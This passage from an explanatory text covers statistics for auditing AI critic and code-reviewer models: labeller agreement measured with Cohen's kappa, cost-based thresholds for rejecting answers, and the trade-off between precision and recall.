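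At least two people should label a sample of the objections independently, and the report should give their agreement on each question before they discuss the cases. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label dominates. If two labellers each uphold 90% of objections at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

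If the labellers agree on 91% of objections and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. Objections the labellers still disagree on after discussion should stay in the report, marked as disputed. Dropping them would leave only the easy cases and make the audit look better than it is.

### Choosing a threshold

Many critics and judges can report how likely they think it is that an answer is wrong. The developer then has to decide how high this probability must be before the audit rejects the answer. Let m be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and c the cost of rejecting a correct one. If the probability q is accurate, rejection is the cheaper choice when

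qm > (1 − q)c, or q > c / (c + m).

If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the audit should reject answers that are more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Models' stated probabilities are often inaccurate, so the developer should first check them on the test set. For example, about 30% of the answers given a 30% probability of being wrong should be wrong.

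Which of the two reviewers is better also depends on m and c. Over the 1,000 answers, the strict reviewer's mistakes add up to 15m + 315c and the lenient reviewer's to 44m + 18c, so the strict reviewer is better only if m is more than about 10 times c. That might be true for code that controls a medical device, but probably not for homework help.

The calculation changes if a person checks each objection before acting on it. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to make comments that maximise

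P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth making if this is above zero, which means that

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that catching a real error now saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 5 more. A comment is then worth checking if its chance of being right is above 15/65, or 23%. The strict reviewer's rejections are right 21% of the time, so on average they aren't worth reading, while the lenient reviewer's rejections are well above the threshold. But if catching each real error saves more than about 2 hours and 45 minutes, the strict reviewer is the better choice because it catches more of them.

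Trębacz and colleagues chose high precision for the reviewer that programmers use, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automatic checks used in training, they put recall first and tolerated more false alarms. A developer who uses one critic for both purposes may therefore need two thresholds.

The developer has to estimate the probability that a comment is correct from labelled objections. The share of comments that lead programmers to change their code, 52.7% for the OpenAI reviewer, is a poor substitute, because people may fix a trivial point to be agreeable or ignore a real bug when busy. The developer should also choose the threshold on one part of the test set and report results on another, since a threshold that suits one sample by chance will do worse on the next. The developer has to check the threshold again when the model that writes the answers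 improves, because wrong answers become rarer.
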